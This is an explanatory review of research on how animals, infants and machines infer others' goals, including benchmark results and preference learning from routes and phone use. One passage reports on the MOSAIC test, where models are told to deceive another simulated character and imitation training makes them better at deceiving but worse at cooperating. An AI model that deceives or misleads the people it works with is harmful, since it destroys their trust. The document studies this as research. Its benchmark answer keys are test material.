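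In the second experiment, one woman did all the teasing and another did all the dropping, and the dogs then chose between them. Just under half of them (47%) went to the clumsy woman first. When both women pointed at bowls, the dogs chose the clumsy woman's bowl 46% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from chance, so the dogs apparently did not conclude that one woman was more willing to feed them in general. But both women had fed the dogs equally often between the failures, which may have cancelled out any preference.

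### Who or what can have a goal

Woodward's test with two toys that change places also works with animals. *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?* (Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde, 2014) used a globe and a watering can. The 19 dogs that saw a woman touch one object looked for 6.5 seconds on average when she switched to the other object, and for 3.9 seconds when she went to the usual object in its new place. Another 21 dogs, which saw a black box bump into the objects instead, showed no significant difference in looking time.

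The dogs may have expected the woman to do something fun with the new object, such as play with it. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they point out that few dogs investigated the objects afterwards. The difference also did not appear in the first test trial of each kind, only in the average over three trials.

Kano and Call (2014) used the stricter measure, predictive gaze. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Apes Share Our Ability to Predict Goal-Oriented Actions*, 19 apes watched videos of a human arm or a mechanical claw repeatedly grabbing either a toy frog or a toy duck. The toys then swapped places, and the arm or claw stopped halfway between them. The apes looked towards the usual toy in its new place when watching the arm, but not when watching the claw. The arm and claw moved in the same way, so the apes were not just following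 an object that had often moved. But they had seen human hands grasp things all their lives, and may have learned from this what hands do.

In *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (2026), Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues had six chimpanzees use a touchscreen to move through a virtual world. The chimpanzees got fruit for catching a virtual pig or boar. In the half of trials that they could not win, a competitor they had never seen before, either a virtual monkey or a coloured shape, reached the prey first or stood beside it as it fell over and disappeared. The researchers recorded whether the chimpanzee reacted emotionally to the competitor, usually by banging on its image.

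The chimpanzees reacted significantly more often to monkeys than to shapes. They lost equally often to both, so frustration at losing does not explain the difference. Even in trials where the competitor left the prey alone, the chimpanzees reacted to a monkey 24 times and to a shape only twice. The competitor's movement had no significant effect, but the result was close to the threshold (p = 0.06), so movement may still matter.

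Rapport Munro and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees recognise agents, meaning beings with goals and perceptions, by their animal features. The experiment tells us less about how chimpanzees work out an agent's goal, because they also reacted to monkeys that stood still. Chimpanzees may still be able to attribute a goal to a shape, as infants do. The infants saw shapes take detours around obstacles, whereas in this experiment the shapes glided along fixed straight lines and the monkeys walked. Rapport Munro and colleagues suggest trying detours next.

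### Helping without a reward

The three human-raised chimpanzees described earlier fetched objects for a caretaker they knew. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary with a man they hardly knew. Another person took a stick from him and put it where only the chimpanzee could get it. The man then either reached for the stick or just looked at it, and he either offered a piece of banana in exchange or had no food.

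In an experiment by Warneken and colleagues, chimpanzees handed a man a stick more often when he reached for it, whether or not he offered them banana. Of the 18 chimpanzees that saw him reach, 12 helped at least once, as did 16 of 18 infants in a similar test with a pen. If the chimpanzees were helping to get food, the banana should have made them help more. But they may have had a habit of giving things to people who reach, because they had been rewarded for it before. In a second test, the chimpanzees that had helped before had to climb to get the stick, and they helped about as often whether or not the man reached. Warneken and colleagues think they remembered that he wanted it, but a habit of returning sticks would produce the same result.

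A third test used a task for which the chimpanzees had no such habit. A chain held a door shut, and only the chimpanzee being tested could release it. In some trials there was food behind the door and another chimpanzee tried to get in. In others the food was behind a different door that neither could open. In the first two of five trials, the nine chimpanzees released the chain 67% of the time when this would help and 56% of the time when it would not. In the last two trials, the figures were 89% and 39%. The chimpanzees may have learned during the test when to release the chain, although they got no food for doing so. They may also have responded to where the other chimpanzee stood, since they released the chain more often when that chimpanzee approached the door.

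Chimpanzees don't always help when they can. In experiments by Vonk et al. (2008), chimpanzees could deliver food to familiar group members with little effort, but were largely indifferent to doing so. Warneken and colleagues explain similar earlier results by noting that the chimpanzees were busy getting their own food and that their partners did nothing to show they needed help.

### Do animals only learn which movements predict food?

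Völter and colleagues point out that a dog might wait longer for a clumsy person than for a teasing one without any idea of what either wants. The dog may know from experience that dropped food often ends up within its reach, and that people snatch food away when they don't want the dog to have it. It would then have learned a rule about what people do, much as a machine can predict a policy without inferring a reward function.

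The best way to test this is to keep the movement the same and change what happened before it. Tomasello describes an experiment in which a person who had been feeding chimpanzees stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. The chimpanzees usually rushed to that bucket. They stayed where they were longer if a call had just come from a walkie-talkie in the same direction, or if someone had thrown the person a clipboard that landed short. A rule based only on standing and turning cannot explain the difference.

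Another experiment of this kind is less convincing. A person twirled a piece of metal on top of a box containing food, and apes waited longer if they had seen the person handle locks on other boxes and then open them. But the apes had also got food from the boxes in those earlier trials, so they may have learned that this sort of handling comes before food.

Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, concede that learned rules could explain almost any single experiment if the rules can refer to context. But they argue that explaining all the experiments would take many rules, and that nobody has evidence that chimpanzees learned them. They also argue that rules for predicting others cannot explain imitation. Six human-raised chimpanzees watched a person operate a device in an odd way, such as switching on a light with a foot. The chimpanzees often copied the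 odd method if the person's hands had been free, but mostly used their own hands if the person had been carrying something heavy. This suggests that they understood why the person had used a foot, though chimpanzees raised by humans may not be typical.

Their last argument is that anyone who explains the ape results by learned rules should explain the infant results the same way, since the experiments are so similar. This is a good reason to judge both sets of results by the same standard, but it doesn't show that either infants or apes represent goals.

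The walkie-talkie and imitation experiments make it unlikely that learned movements alone explain the chimpanzees' behaviour. Much of this evidence comes from one group in Leipzig, so independent replications would be valuable. The learned-movement explanation remains possible for Tonkean macaques, because the shutter and the pebble could account for most of what they did. It also remains possible for the dogs that waited longer for the clumsy woman. Woodward's test gives only modest evidence that dogs do more than follow learned rules.

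### What people who build learning systems can take from this

Applying these results to machines is an extrapolation, since none of the researchers set out to advise people who build them. The simplest lesson is that a system may not need language to infer goals. Canteloup and Meunier suggest that animals might represent what others do in images instead of words.

Animals can also infer a goal without using that inference in every situation. The dogs in Vienna distinguished teasing from clumsiness but did not use the difference to choose between two people. Similarly, Yamamoto (2021), in *“Unwilling” versus “Unable”*, argues that chimpanzees have the cognitive basis for some social behaviours that they don't show in everyday life. By extension, a machine may pass one test of goal inference but fail to use the same inference elsewhere. It may also understand what a person wants without helping.

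Animals can use their understanding of others to compete as well as to help. Call and Tomasello report that researchers got many more positive results once they had chimpanzees compete for food instead of cooperate. For example, low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a barrier hid from a dominant rival, but not when the barrier was transparent. Tomasello theorises that competition for food drove the evolution of these skills. A machine's ability to infer what people want is therefore not evidence that it will help them get it.

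Finally, animals and people share many needs, and apes have bodies much like ours. A chimpanzee that sees someone reach for a banana already knows that bananas are worth having. Tomasello proposes that apes understand others partly by attributing to them the mental states they notice in themselves. Kano et al. (2019) provide some support for this. Their apes first learned from their own experience whether a new barrier was opaque or see-through. All of them then watched the same video, in which an actor went behind the barrier while someone moved a hidden object. Only the apes that had learned that the barrier was opaque looked towards the place where the actor would wrongly search. This experiment concerns what others can see, but Marshall-Pescini and colleagues cite similar evidence about goals from a study in which macaques treated a person's actions as goal-directed only if the actions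 were familiar.

Shared needs give an animal a good initial guess, or prior in Bayes' rule, about which goals are likely before it has seen any behaviour. A machine that does not eat or feel cold has to get that prior from its designers or from data about people. But it has no tastes of its own to project onto others, unlike the 14-month-olds who offered crackers to someone who wanted broccoli.

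## Machines given the tasks used with infants

Researchers have tested infants, neural networks that learn from examples, and a program with built-in assumptions about people on the same cartoons. The program did far better than those early networks. Some much larger models now match adults on a similar task, although adding built-in assumptions to such models often still helps.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

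*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns several infant experiments into short cartoons. The cartoons show a grid from above, where simple shapes without eyes or limbs move around walls to reach objects. Each episode starts with eight familiarisation videos, in which an agent behaves consistently. A test video follows, with an expected or unexpected ending.

The expected ending usually looks less familiar than the unexpected one, as in Woodward's experiment, which the first task in the table copies. An observer that only notices appearances should therefore find the expected ending more surprising. Researchers measure an infant's surprise by how long the infant looks, and a network's by how badly it predicts the agent's next movement or the next video frame.

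| Task | What the agent does in the eight videos | Ending that should be more surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Object or place | Goes to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place | Goes to the other object after the two swap places |
| Several agents | Goes to the same one of two objects, in varying places | The same agent goes to the other object (a new agent doing so should be less surprising) |
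| Inaccessible goal | Goes to the same one of two objects, in varying places | Goes to the other object although nothing blocks the usual one |
| Efficient agent | Takes short paths around walls | Takes a needlessly long path after the walls change |
| Inefficient agent | Takes the same curved paths with no walls in the way | Takes a needlessly long path (observers may have no expectation) |
| Tool | Fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object | Goes to the key when the barrier no longer blocks the object |

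### What infants and the first networks expected

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed these cartoons to 58 infants aged 11 months over video calls. Each task had 47 to 49 infants, and the researchers fixed their analysis in advance.

The infants looked longer when the agent switched to the other object (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.008). In the other four tasks, looking times did not differ significantly. The object-switching result only just passes the usual threshold for significance, and the infants showed no overall preference for unexpected endings across the six tasks combined. The result is credible mainly because 24 infants in an earlier round and the infants in Woodward's experiment had shown the same pattern.

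The four null results may be due more to the design of the cartoons than to limits in what infants understand. In the task with several agents, the new agent appeared only in the ending that was meant to be less surprising, and its novelty may have held the infants' attention. In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls moved before the test, so infants may have thought the agent was now somewhere else. The infants had also never used the key, and earlier studies found that infants understand an unfamiliar tool better after handling it.

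Stojnić and colleagues found no significant difference between infants' responses to the efficient and inefficient agents, and conclude that infants expect efficiency even from an agent that has always been inefficient. The evidence for this is weak because the infants did not look significantly longer at the inefficient agent's detour, and a sample of this size could easily miss a real difference between the two tasks.

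The researchers also tested three neural networks on the same videos. They had trained the networks on thousands of similar cartoons that contained the elements of the test tasks but never an unexpected ending. All three networks predicted that an efficient agent would keep taking efficient paths. But when the objects swapped places, one network predicted that the agent would return to the old place, and the other two made no clear prediction.

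Some of the networks' apparent successes came from shortcuts. They seemed to understand that the agent no longer needed the key when the barrier had disappeared, but they failed when a barrier was still on the screen and blocked nothing. One network also passed the inaccessible-goal task, possibly because it had learned that agents go to objects and that walls block their way. With that rule, it could predict that the agent would go to the only reachable object without inferring which object the agent prefers.

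None of the networks closely matched the infants. On a scale where 0 means identical responses, their distances from the infants ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, while a dummy model that rated all endings equally surprising had a distance of only 0.14. The dummy did well partly because the infants showed clear expectations in only two tasks. These small networks are now outdated, and their scores don't show what current models can do.

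### Inverse planning

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum modelled how people infer goals as planning in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning does this for every goal the agent might have, then uses Bayes' rule to compare the results with what the agent did, as the observer in the coffee example did with two sets of preferences.

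Inverse planning often needs less evidence than inferring a whole reward function, because it only chooses among a few possible goals. Its predictions also change when the surroundings change, because the planner finds a new shortest path.

Applying this to video is harder than it looks because the program must first classify each shape as an agent, an object or a wall.

### A model that learns preferences and efficiency

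Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model that uses inverse planning to learn what each agent is like. It is hierarchical because it infers the agent's goal in each video and, at a higher level, the preferences and efficiency that persist across videos. It works in five steps:

1. The model starts with a prior over preferred objects. It considers every possible strength of preference equally likely, so with two objects each has a 50% chance of being the agent's first goal.
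2. It also starts with a prior over the agent's efficiency, which is the parameter beta in the Boltzmann formula. Beta can take five values between 0.2 and 0.8.
3. For each possible goal and each value of beta, the model finds the cheapest path and uses the Boltzmann formula to predict the agent's movements. Suppose one step follows the cheapest path and another adds 2 to the cost of the journey. The direct step is about five times as likely if beta is 0.8, but only 1.5 times as likely if beta is 0.2.
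4. After each video, the model updates both estimates with Bayes' rule. Needless detours make a low beta more probable, and visits to an object make it a more probable goal next time.
5. During the test video, the model computes three surprise scores. They measure how far its estimate of the goal shifts, how far its estimate of beta shifts, and how improbable the movements were. It converts each score into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three together, so one big surprise is enough to make the ending implausible.

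For two objects, such as a ball and a cube, the update in the fourth step has a simple form if it is clear which one the agent visited each time:

P(next goal is the ball) = (1 + visits to the ball) / (2 + visits to either object)

The probability is 2/3 after one visit to the ball and 9/10 after eight. The table shows what the model's formulas and fitted settings give for an agent that went to the ball in all eight videos. It covers only the surprise about the goal.

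| Test video | Probability the model gave this goal beforehand | Surprise score | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the ball | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| The agent goes to the cube | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| A new agent goes to the cube | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| The agent goes to the cube because walls surround the ball | 1 | 0 | More than 0.99 |

In the third row, the model has no data on the new agent, so it returns to its prior. In the last row, it removes the unreachable ball from the list of possible goals before predicting.

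Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the model on many pairs of episodes that differed only in their endings. A system scores a point when it rates the expected ending as more plausible, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

| Task | Infants aged 11 months | Bayesian model | Three neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object or place | Looked longer at the unexpected ending | 99.7% | 26–48% |
| Several agents | No significant difference | 99.2% | 48–50% |
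| Inaccessible goal | No significant difference | 99.7% | 74–82% |
| Efficient agent repeats an old path | Looked longer at the unexpected ending | 94.9% | 93–99% |
| Inefficient agent | No significant difference | 96.6% | 50–74% |
| Tool | No significant difference | 98.5% | 67–80% |

The lowest score, 26%, is well below chance because that network consistently expected the agent to return to the old place.

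The comparison gave the Bayesian model several advantages. It read the positions of agents and objects from data files, whereas the networks had to learn from examples how the cartoon world works. Its designers also built in how agents move and what keys do. They tuned its plausibility scores on 220 artificial episodes that included unexpected endings, while the networks saw no such endings in training. The result shows that these built-in assumptions are enough to solve the tasks, but not that a network could never learn them.

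### Passing tests on which infants show no effect

The model scored above 96% on all four tasks on which infants showed no significant effect. These scores show that it agrees with the benchmark's designers about which endings are expected, not that it understands agents better than an 11-month-old. The designers based their choices on earlier studies, which often used different displays or older children. For example, the task with several agents draws on an experiment in which infants aged 9 and 13 months expected a person to keep reaching for the same toy but had no such expectation of someone new.

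As a theory of how infants think, the model succeeds at too many tasks. It rates one ending as far more plausible than the other even in tasks where infants looked at both for almost the same time. A better theory would also predict when infants fail to show an expectation, perhaps by accounting for their attraction to novelty or their doubt about whether a changed room is still the same place. The infants may well have had some of the expectations without showing them, but we cannot tell from their looking times.

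Whether the model resembles an infant matters less to someone building a useful machine, but the scores are not all equally informative. The designers added a rule that removes unreachable objects from the possible goals, so success on the inaccessible-goal task mainly shows that the rule works. The model does learn each agent's preferences and efficiency, and eight videos are enough because it excludes many explanations from the start. For instance, it allows only positive values of beta, so it cannot infer that an agent systematically avoids what it wants.

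### How newer models do

Nobody appears to have published scores for the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark or on AGENT, a 2021 benchmark that also tests whether machines expect agents to pursue objects efficiently. AGENT's designers checked its answers against adults' judgements instead of infants' looking times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that inverse planning also generalised better than neural networks on AGENT.

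*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) contains the closest test of recent models. In a version of Woodward's task, a person or animal walks to one of two objects, which then swap places. The viewer chooses between two pictures of what happens next. In a second version, a pendulum pushes a ball or another inanimate thing towards one of the objects. The correct picture shows a person or animal going to the same object as before, or an inanimate thing going to the same place. The table gives results from the paper's March 2026 version, with 100 trials in each condition and 200 adults for comparison.

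| | Person or animal | Inanimate thing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 65.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 51.5% |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | 44% |

A model that always chose the same place would average 50% across the two conditions, so the average is the best guide to whether a model treats people and things differently. The four weaker models, all older or smaller, average close to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 made some distinction between people and things. It usually chose the same place, even for people, but it chose the same object 37% of the time for people and only 6% of the time for inanimate things. Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as the adults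 in both conditions. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores are a lower bound on what is possible now.

The task has no definite right answer, since a person who walked to a cake once might want the bag next time. The Bayesian model would give only a two in three chance of a second visit to the cake. A quarter of the adults gave the "wrong" answer, and a model that disagrees with the answer key may differ only in how stable it assumes people's goals to be.

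Treger and Ullman also trained two smaller networks on a similar task. One received a label indicating whether the actor was animate, but no information about what the label implied. It learned the task perfectly from 320 examples, while the other reached about 80% accuracy with the same number and 87% with four times as many. A useful distinction can therefore speed up learning even if nobody builds in the rule for using it. This approach lies between the Bayesian model, whose designers supplied most of the rules, and networks that learn everything from data.

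### Combining language models with inverse planning

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, June 2025) tests a combined approach called LIRAS. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, translates the pictures and written instructions into a formal description of the scene, and a separate program then performs inverse planning on it. This removes much of the work of describing each new world by hand.

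The researchers compared LIRAS's answers with human judgements. In one task, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and the observer infers which food the student wants. LIRAS's answers had a correlation of 0.75 with people's, compared with 0.45 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.15 for GPT-4o. In another, the observer infers how much an astronaut values different packages from the terrain the astronaut crosses to collect them. LIRAS's correlation was 0.87 and o3's was 0.33, though o3 was slightly better at inferring how hard each terrain was to cross.

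On maze tasks with locked doors, o3 and LIRAS did about equally well until the researchers changed a rule so that one key could open several doors. In one maze, people now judged two gems equally likely to be the player's goal, because the same key also gave access to a gem that had previously needed more keys. LIRAS made the same adjustment, but the other models still favoured one gem. Across the mazes with this rule, the correlation with people's judgments was 0.75 for LIRAS and 0.52 for o3.

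Poor vision was only part of the problem. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received the formal description but answered without the planning program, its correlation on the food-truck question was just 0.19. However, all the tasks took place on simple grids with clearly stated rules, which suit a planner much better than an ordinary kitchen does.

Two later results also favour built-in structure. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (November 2026) reports how often models correctly identify an agent's goal after seeing half its path. The structured model was right 36% of the time, both for agents seen in training and for new ones. The three alternatives were right 28–32% of the time for familiar agents and 26–29% for new ones.

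In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, October 2026), GPT-4o combined with a structured method of inference scored 92.6% and 95% on two benchmarks about people's beliefs and goals. The method keeps a separate record of what each character has seen. In a test where objects moved without a character noticing, adding these records raised accuracy on the character's beliefs from 22% to 99%. With or without the records, the system always identified the objects' real locations. A system without such records could easily misread the walk to the closed café.

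### Goals in everyday video

Models also have to infer goals from recordings of ordinary life. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a benchmark for wearable assistants, such as ones built into glasses. When choosing from a list of possible goals, people were right 93% of the time and the best vision-language model 84%. But when models had to propose a goal themselves, as they usually would outside a test, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time.

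Some errors have little to do with understanding people. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) describes someone who says aloud that they are looking for their keys. The speech software produced an empty transcript, so the model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, missed the best clue. In another case, a model had to tell whether someone wanted to look up a flower or share a picture of it, which is hard to observe.

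*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, April 2026) infers a person's goal from video in two steps. One video-language model proposes up to five goals, and a second chooses the one that best explains the video. The paper reports accuracy of up to 80%, which matches human performance on its test. But the method assumes that the person is not deceiving anyone or trying to do something impossible, which excludes cases such as the experimenter who only pretended to offer food to a chimpanzee.

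### Acting on an inference about someone else

The dogs in Vienna behaved differently towards teasing and clumsiness, but did not use the difference to choose between two people. In August 2026, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf examined a similar gap in machines in *Belief Without Behavior*, using a test called MOSAIC. Two simulated characters share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. Only the first character knows which one. It has to help the second find the money in some trials and mislead it in others, using movement, gaze, facial expressions and occasional speech. The box that opens after ten rounds is the one the second character has come closest to.

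The researchers tested 11 vision-language models, with 200 trials each. None could reliably both send clear signals and respond to them. The largest InternVL model tested, with 14 billion parameters, moved and looked towards the correct box when it was supposed to help, but the second character, run by the same model, ignored these signals. Other models kept choosing the box on the same side and were sometimes correct because the money happened to be there. Telling a model to consider what the other character believed did not reliably change its behaviour.

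PCM-LLM, a system from an earlier project by Yan and colleagues, succeeded in every condition. It has a separate component for tracking beliefs and using them to choose actions. The second character almost always followed the first character's signals when the first was not trying to deceive, and often went to the wrong box when it was. The researchers then trained two InternVL models to imitate PCM-LLM's actions. Both became better at deceiving but worse at cooperating.

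The test covered only open models with at most 15 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models. It also had no human participants for comparison. Despite the paper's title, none of the scores measures what a model believed separately from what it did. A character that ignores a glance at a box may have missed the glance, misunderstood it, or understood it without acting on it. Yan and colleagues therefore show that these models fail at a task that requires both inference and action, but not at which step.

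### Developmental milestones as tests

Much of this work grew out of an attempt to measure machines against child development. DARPA (2018), the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme with milestones from developmental psychology as its targets. Systems would progress through three levels: predicting what happens, learning from experience and solving problems. DARPA's *Machine Common Sense* page lists objects, agents and places as the areas to cover.

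The milestones run from birth to 18 months, according to TechHQ's *DARPA wants to give AI common sense using child psychology*. For example, The Wire reports that between 9 and 15 months infants come to understand what another person can see, and that by 18 months they can recognise when someone needs help. The programme helped fund the infant experiments on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and the Bayesian model that solved it. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) describes AGENT as part of the same effort.

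Children develop in a fairly regular order, so a child who has reached a later milestone has usually reached the earlier ones. An 18-month-old who hands a stranger a dropped marker can almost certainly also recognise objects and follow a moving hand. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to machines, with tests arranged by Jean Piaget's stages of development. But a machine can pass later milestones without the earlier ones. *BabyVision* (January 2026) tested multimodal models on 388 visual questions and found them far behind people on basic visual skills that children develop early, despite their strength on more advanced tasks.

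A machine may also pass because its training resembled the test. The infants saw eight videos before each test, while the networks had trained on thousands. Text versions of classic experiments are even less informative, since books and websites discuss many of them at length. Dhole (2026) noted in *BABYREASONINGBENCH* that such versions are trivial for the most capable models, and so used them to study small models trained on the kind of language children hear. One of these models correctly answered 9 of 11 questions about false beliefs in one format, but only 4 of 11 in another. The exact gap is uncertain with so few questions, but a child who understood false beliefs would probably not lose that ability when the story changed.

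Making a machine's training more like a child's experience does not guarantee childlike understanding either. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned mostly from videos paired with what caregivers said. The model could apply some of what it learned to unfamiliar tasks, but the researchers judged that it generalised far less well than infants do.

A more convincing test would vary details that should not matter as well as those that should. The networks that seemed to understand the key would have passed a test that only removed the barrier, but they failed when a harmless barrier stayed on the screen.

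## What routes, phone records and clicks reveal about wishes

The designers of the infant cartoons knew what each shape wanted because they had decided it, but nobody has a known right answer for a driver on the way to work. Researchers who infer preferences from records of everyday life therefore usually test their inferences by predicting what people do next. This test works well for routes but less well for phones and social media, where people do many things they didn't plan and later wish they hadn't done.

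### Learning from 110 million trips

The largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning is in Google Maps, according to Rawat and Rust. Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used about 110 million trips to infer what travellers care about besides speed. They modelled the world's roads as a Markov decision process with 200 million states, in which each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn onto the next one. The algorithm received the expected travel time, length, surface and speed limit of every stretch, and searched for rewards under which the routes people took would score higher than the alternatives.

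The rewards are never positive, so one can read them as penalties. A small neural network computes part of each penalty from the road's features. The rest is a separate adjustment for each road segment, and these adjustments account for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters.

Barnes and colleagues report that this improved route quality by 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers such as mopeds. They measure quality as the share of trips in which the recommended route exactly matches the one the person took.

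| | Fastest route | Fastest route with hand-set penalties | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars worldwide, exact match | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Cars worldwide, average overlap | 65.4% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Two-wheelers in nine urban areas, exact match | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |
| Two-wheelers in nine urban areas, average overlap | 70.5% | 71.5% | 75.9% |

The 16% is the relative gain from 42.8% to 49.6%, or about seven percentage points. Half of the recommended car routes still differ from the ones people took, but exact matching is a strict test. The average drive covers about 100 stretches of road, and a single different side street counts as a failure. On overlap, a more lenient measure, the gain for cars was only three points. Neither measure shows whether drivers were happy with their routes. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) mentions improvements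 in live tests with users but gives no figures for them.

The researchers also compared behavioural models in the nine urban areas, using the same kind of reward function for each. A model in which drivers always take the best route matched 46.8% of car trips, while three models that allow for some randomness matched between 49.9% and 50.3%. The most accurate one assumes that drivers weigh every option over the next ten stretches of road and simplify beyond that, though its lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. The detail of the reward function mattered more than the choice of behavioural model, as the same model matched only 45.5% of trips when the reward was a simple weighted sum of road features.

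Some of that detail has little to do with what drivers like. In Nottingham, Google's map marked a road as private because it has a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and many drivers went through it. The learned adjustment for that road was large and positive, which cancelled the penalty for private roads and fixed the directions. The adjustment reflects an error in the map rather than a special fondness for the road, because a learner that takes the map as given can only account for such an error by changing the reward. If somebody locked the gate, the adjustment would keep sending drivers there until enough new trips came in.

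### Why route choice suits the method

The driver has typed in the destination, so the goal is known and only the trade-offs have to be inferred, such as how many extra minutes a person would drive to avoid an unpaved road. Apart from errors like the one in Nottingham, the map also shows the alternative routes, whereas someone observing the walk to the coffee has to guess the alternatives.

One reward function also serves every destination, because a new destination changes only where the trip ends. A machine that copied drivers' turns would need separate directions for each destination, so with 200 million possible destinations, a full table of directions would be 200 million times as long as the table for one destination. Google can compute each road's reward once, store it, and use an ordinary search program to find the best route whenever someone asks.

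Google Maps recommends routes on the same roads where people drove. Different preferences could explain those drivers' choices, but this ambiguity in the inferred rewards does little harm while the environment stays the same. Google can give good directions without knowing whether drivers take the ring road because they like it or because they dislike the centre.

One weakness is that the trips come from people who had navigation switched on, and some of them took a road because the app suggested it. This probably doesn't explain the improvement, since it would have helped the older routes in the comparison at least as much. But it means the records contain less evidence about roads the app never suggested.

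### Predicting the next action on a phone

Phone records are harder to interpret than routes because phone users don't enter a destination. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) studied a month of ordinary phone use by 20 people, totalling 1,800 hours of screen time. They used a vision-language model to turn screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions.

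The researchers then trained a model called LongNAP to predict what each person would do next. It first generates a note about what the person seems to be doing, based on their latest actions, and uses the note to search a memory of earlier notes about the same person. It then combines the results with the latest actions to predict the next few actions. The training needs no human labels because the researchers can wait to see what the person does. Another language model scores how similar the prediction is to the real actions, from 0 to 1. Notes that led to good predictions go into the memory.

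LongNAP's average score was 39% higher than that of the best alternative, a model given instructions but not trained on the person's data. Even so, only 17.1% of LongNAP's predicted sequences scored 0.5 or more, which Shaikh and colleagues count as a good match. Among the predictions in which LongNAP was most confident, 26% scored that high.

A score of 0.5 allows large mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a person at a computer keeps switching between a cricket match and some charts. A predicted sequence that goes from the match to the charts, but then to a recommended video and its comments, scores 0.52. But a person could do thousands of different things next, and the descriptions used for training were imperfect. In a check on three ten-minute computer sessions, the best version of the labelling software scored 0.70 for similarity to descriptions written by people.

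Better predictions of what a person will do would not show what the person wants. Shaikh and colleagues describe someone who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A good model predicts another snooze. The person may have decided to sleep in, in which case a helpful phone would stop ringing. Or they may be desperate to get up and unable to, in which case it should ring louder. LongNAP learns a policy, which describes how a person acts, and that policy is the same in both cases.

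### Purposes, and whether help is welcome

One way to learn the purpose of an action is to ask the person doing it. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used records from 90 people whose phones prompted them to state briefly what they were doing whenever they switched apps. A typical purpose is "Order a no-ice Starbucks Latte via Meituan" (Meituan is a Chinese delivery app). The system has to divide a stream of taps and swipes into stretches with one purpose each, and describe each one. It then predicts the next purpose from earlier ones, the time and a profile of the person, and carries it out if the person confirms.

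Training on these data raised accuracy by 32 percentage points for recognising the purpose of what someone had just done, but only by about 10 for predicting their next purpose, which is harder. The researchers also used language models to generate more users and behaviour, bringing the collection to 72,511 purposes and over 700,000 actions. Language models generated two of its three parts, so a high score on those parts partly measures agreement with another model's account of why people use their phones.

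The purposes are also shallow. The goal "order a latte" doesn't reveal whether the person likes lattes, needs to stay awake or is buying one for a colleague. An assistant would need this information to suggest a suitable alternative when the café is closed.

A system that knows what someone is trying to do may still not know whether they want help. In *Proactive Computing*, a survey of systems that act before anyone asks, Lee (2026) argues that deciding whether to act is harder than improving predictions. Someone struggling with a spreadsheet may want a machine to finish it, or may be trying to learn how.

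*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant that tries to learn about its user from experience. One part watches the screen and records what the person is doing and probably wants. Coco uses these records to build a list of general statements about the person, each linked to the observations that support it, and revises them as new evidence comes in. It also decides at each moment whether to offer help.

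Coco treats its decision to offer help as correct if the person accepts the offer and as a mistake if they dismiss it. That rule alone would teach it to stay quiet, because only an offer can be dismissed. Coco therefore also looks for times when it stayed quiet and the person then got stuck, repeated the same operation or turned to an AI tool, and it counts these as missed opportunities. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are only possible missed opportunities, because a person may repeat something on purpose.

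Over a week of use by ten people, Coco's average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The F1 score is high only if most of the assistant's offers of help are welcome and it also offers help at most of the moments when help would be welcome. An assistant would score 0.5 if half its offers were welcome and it offered help at half of those moments. A few days of feedback helped a great deal, at least for these ten people, but Coco was still often wrong about when to offer help.

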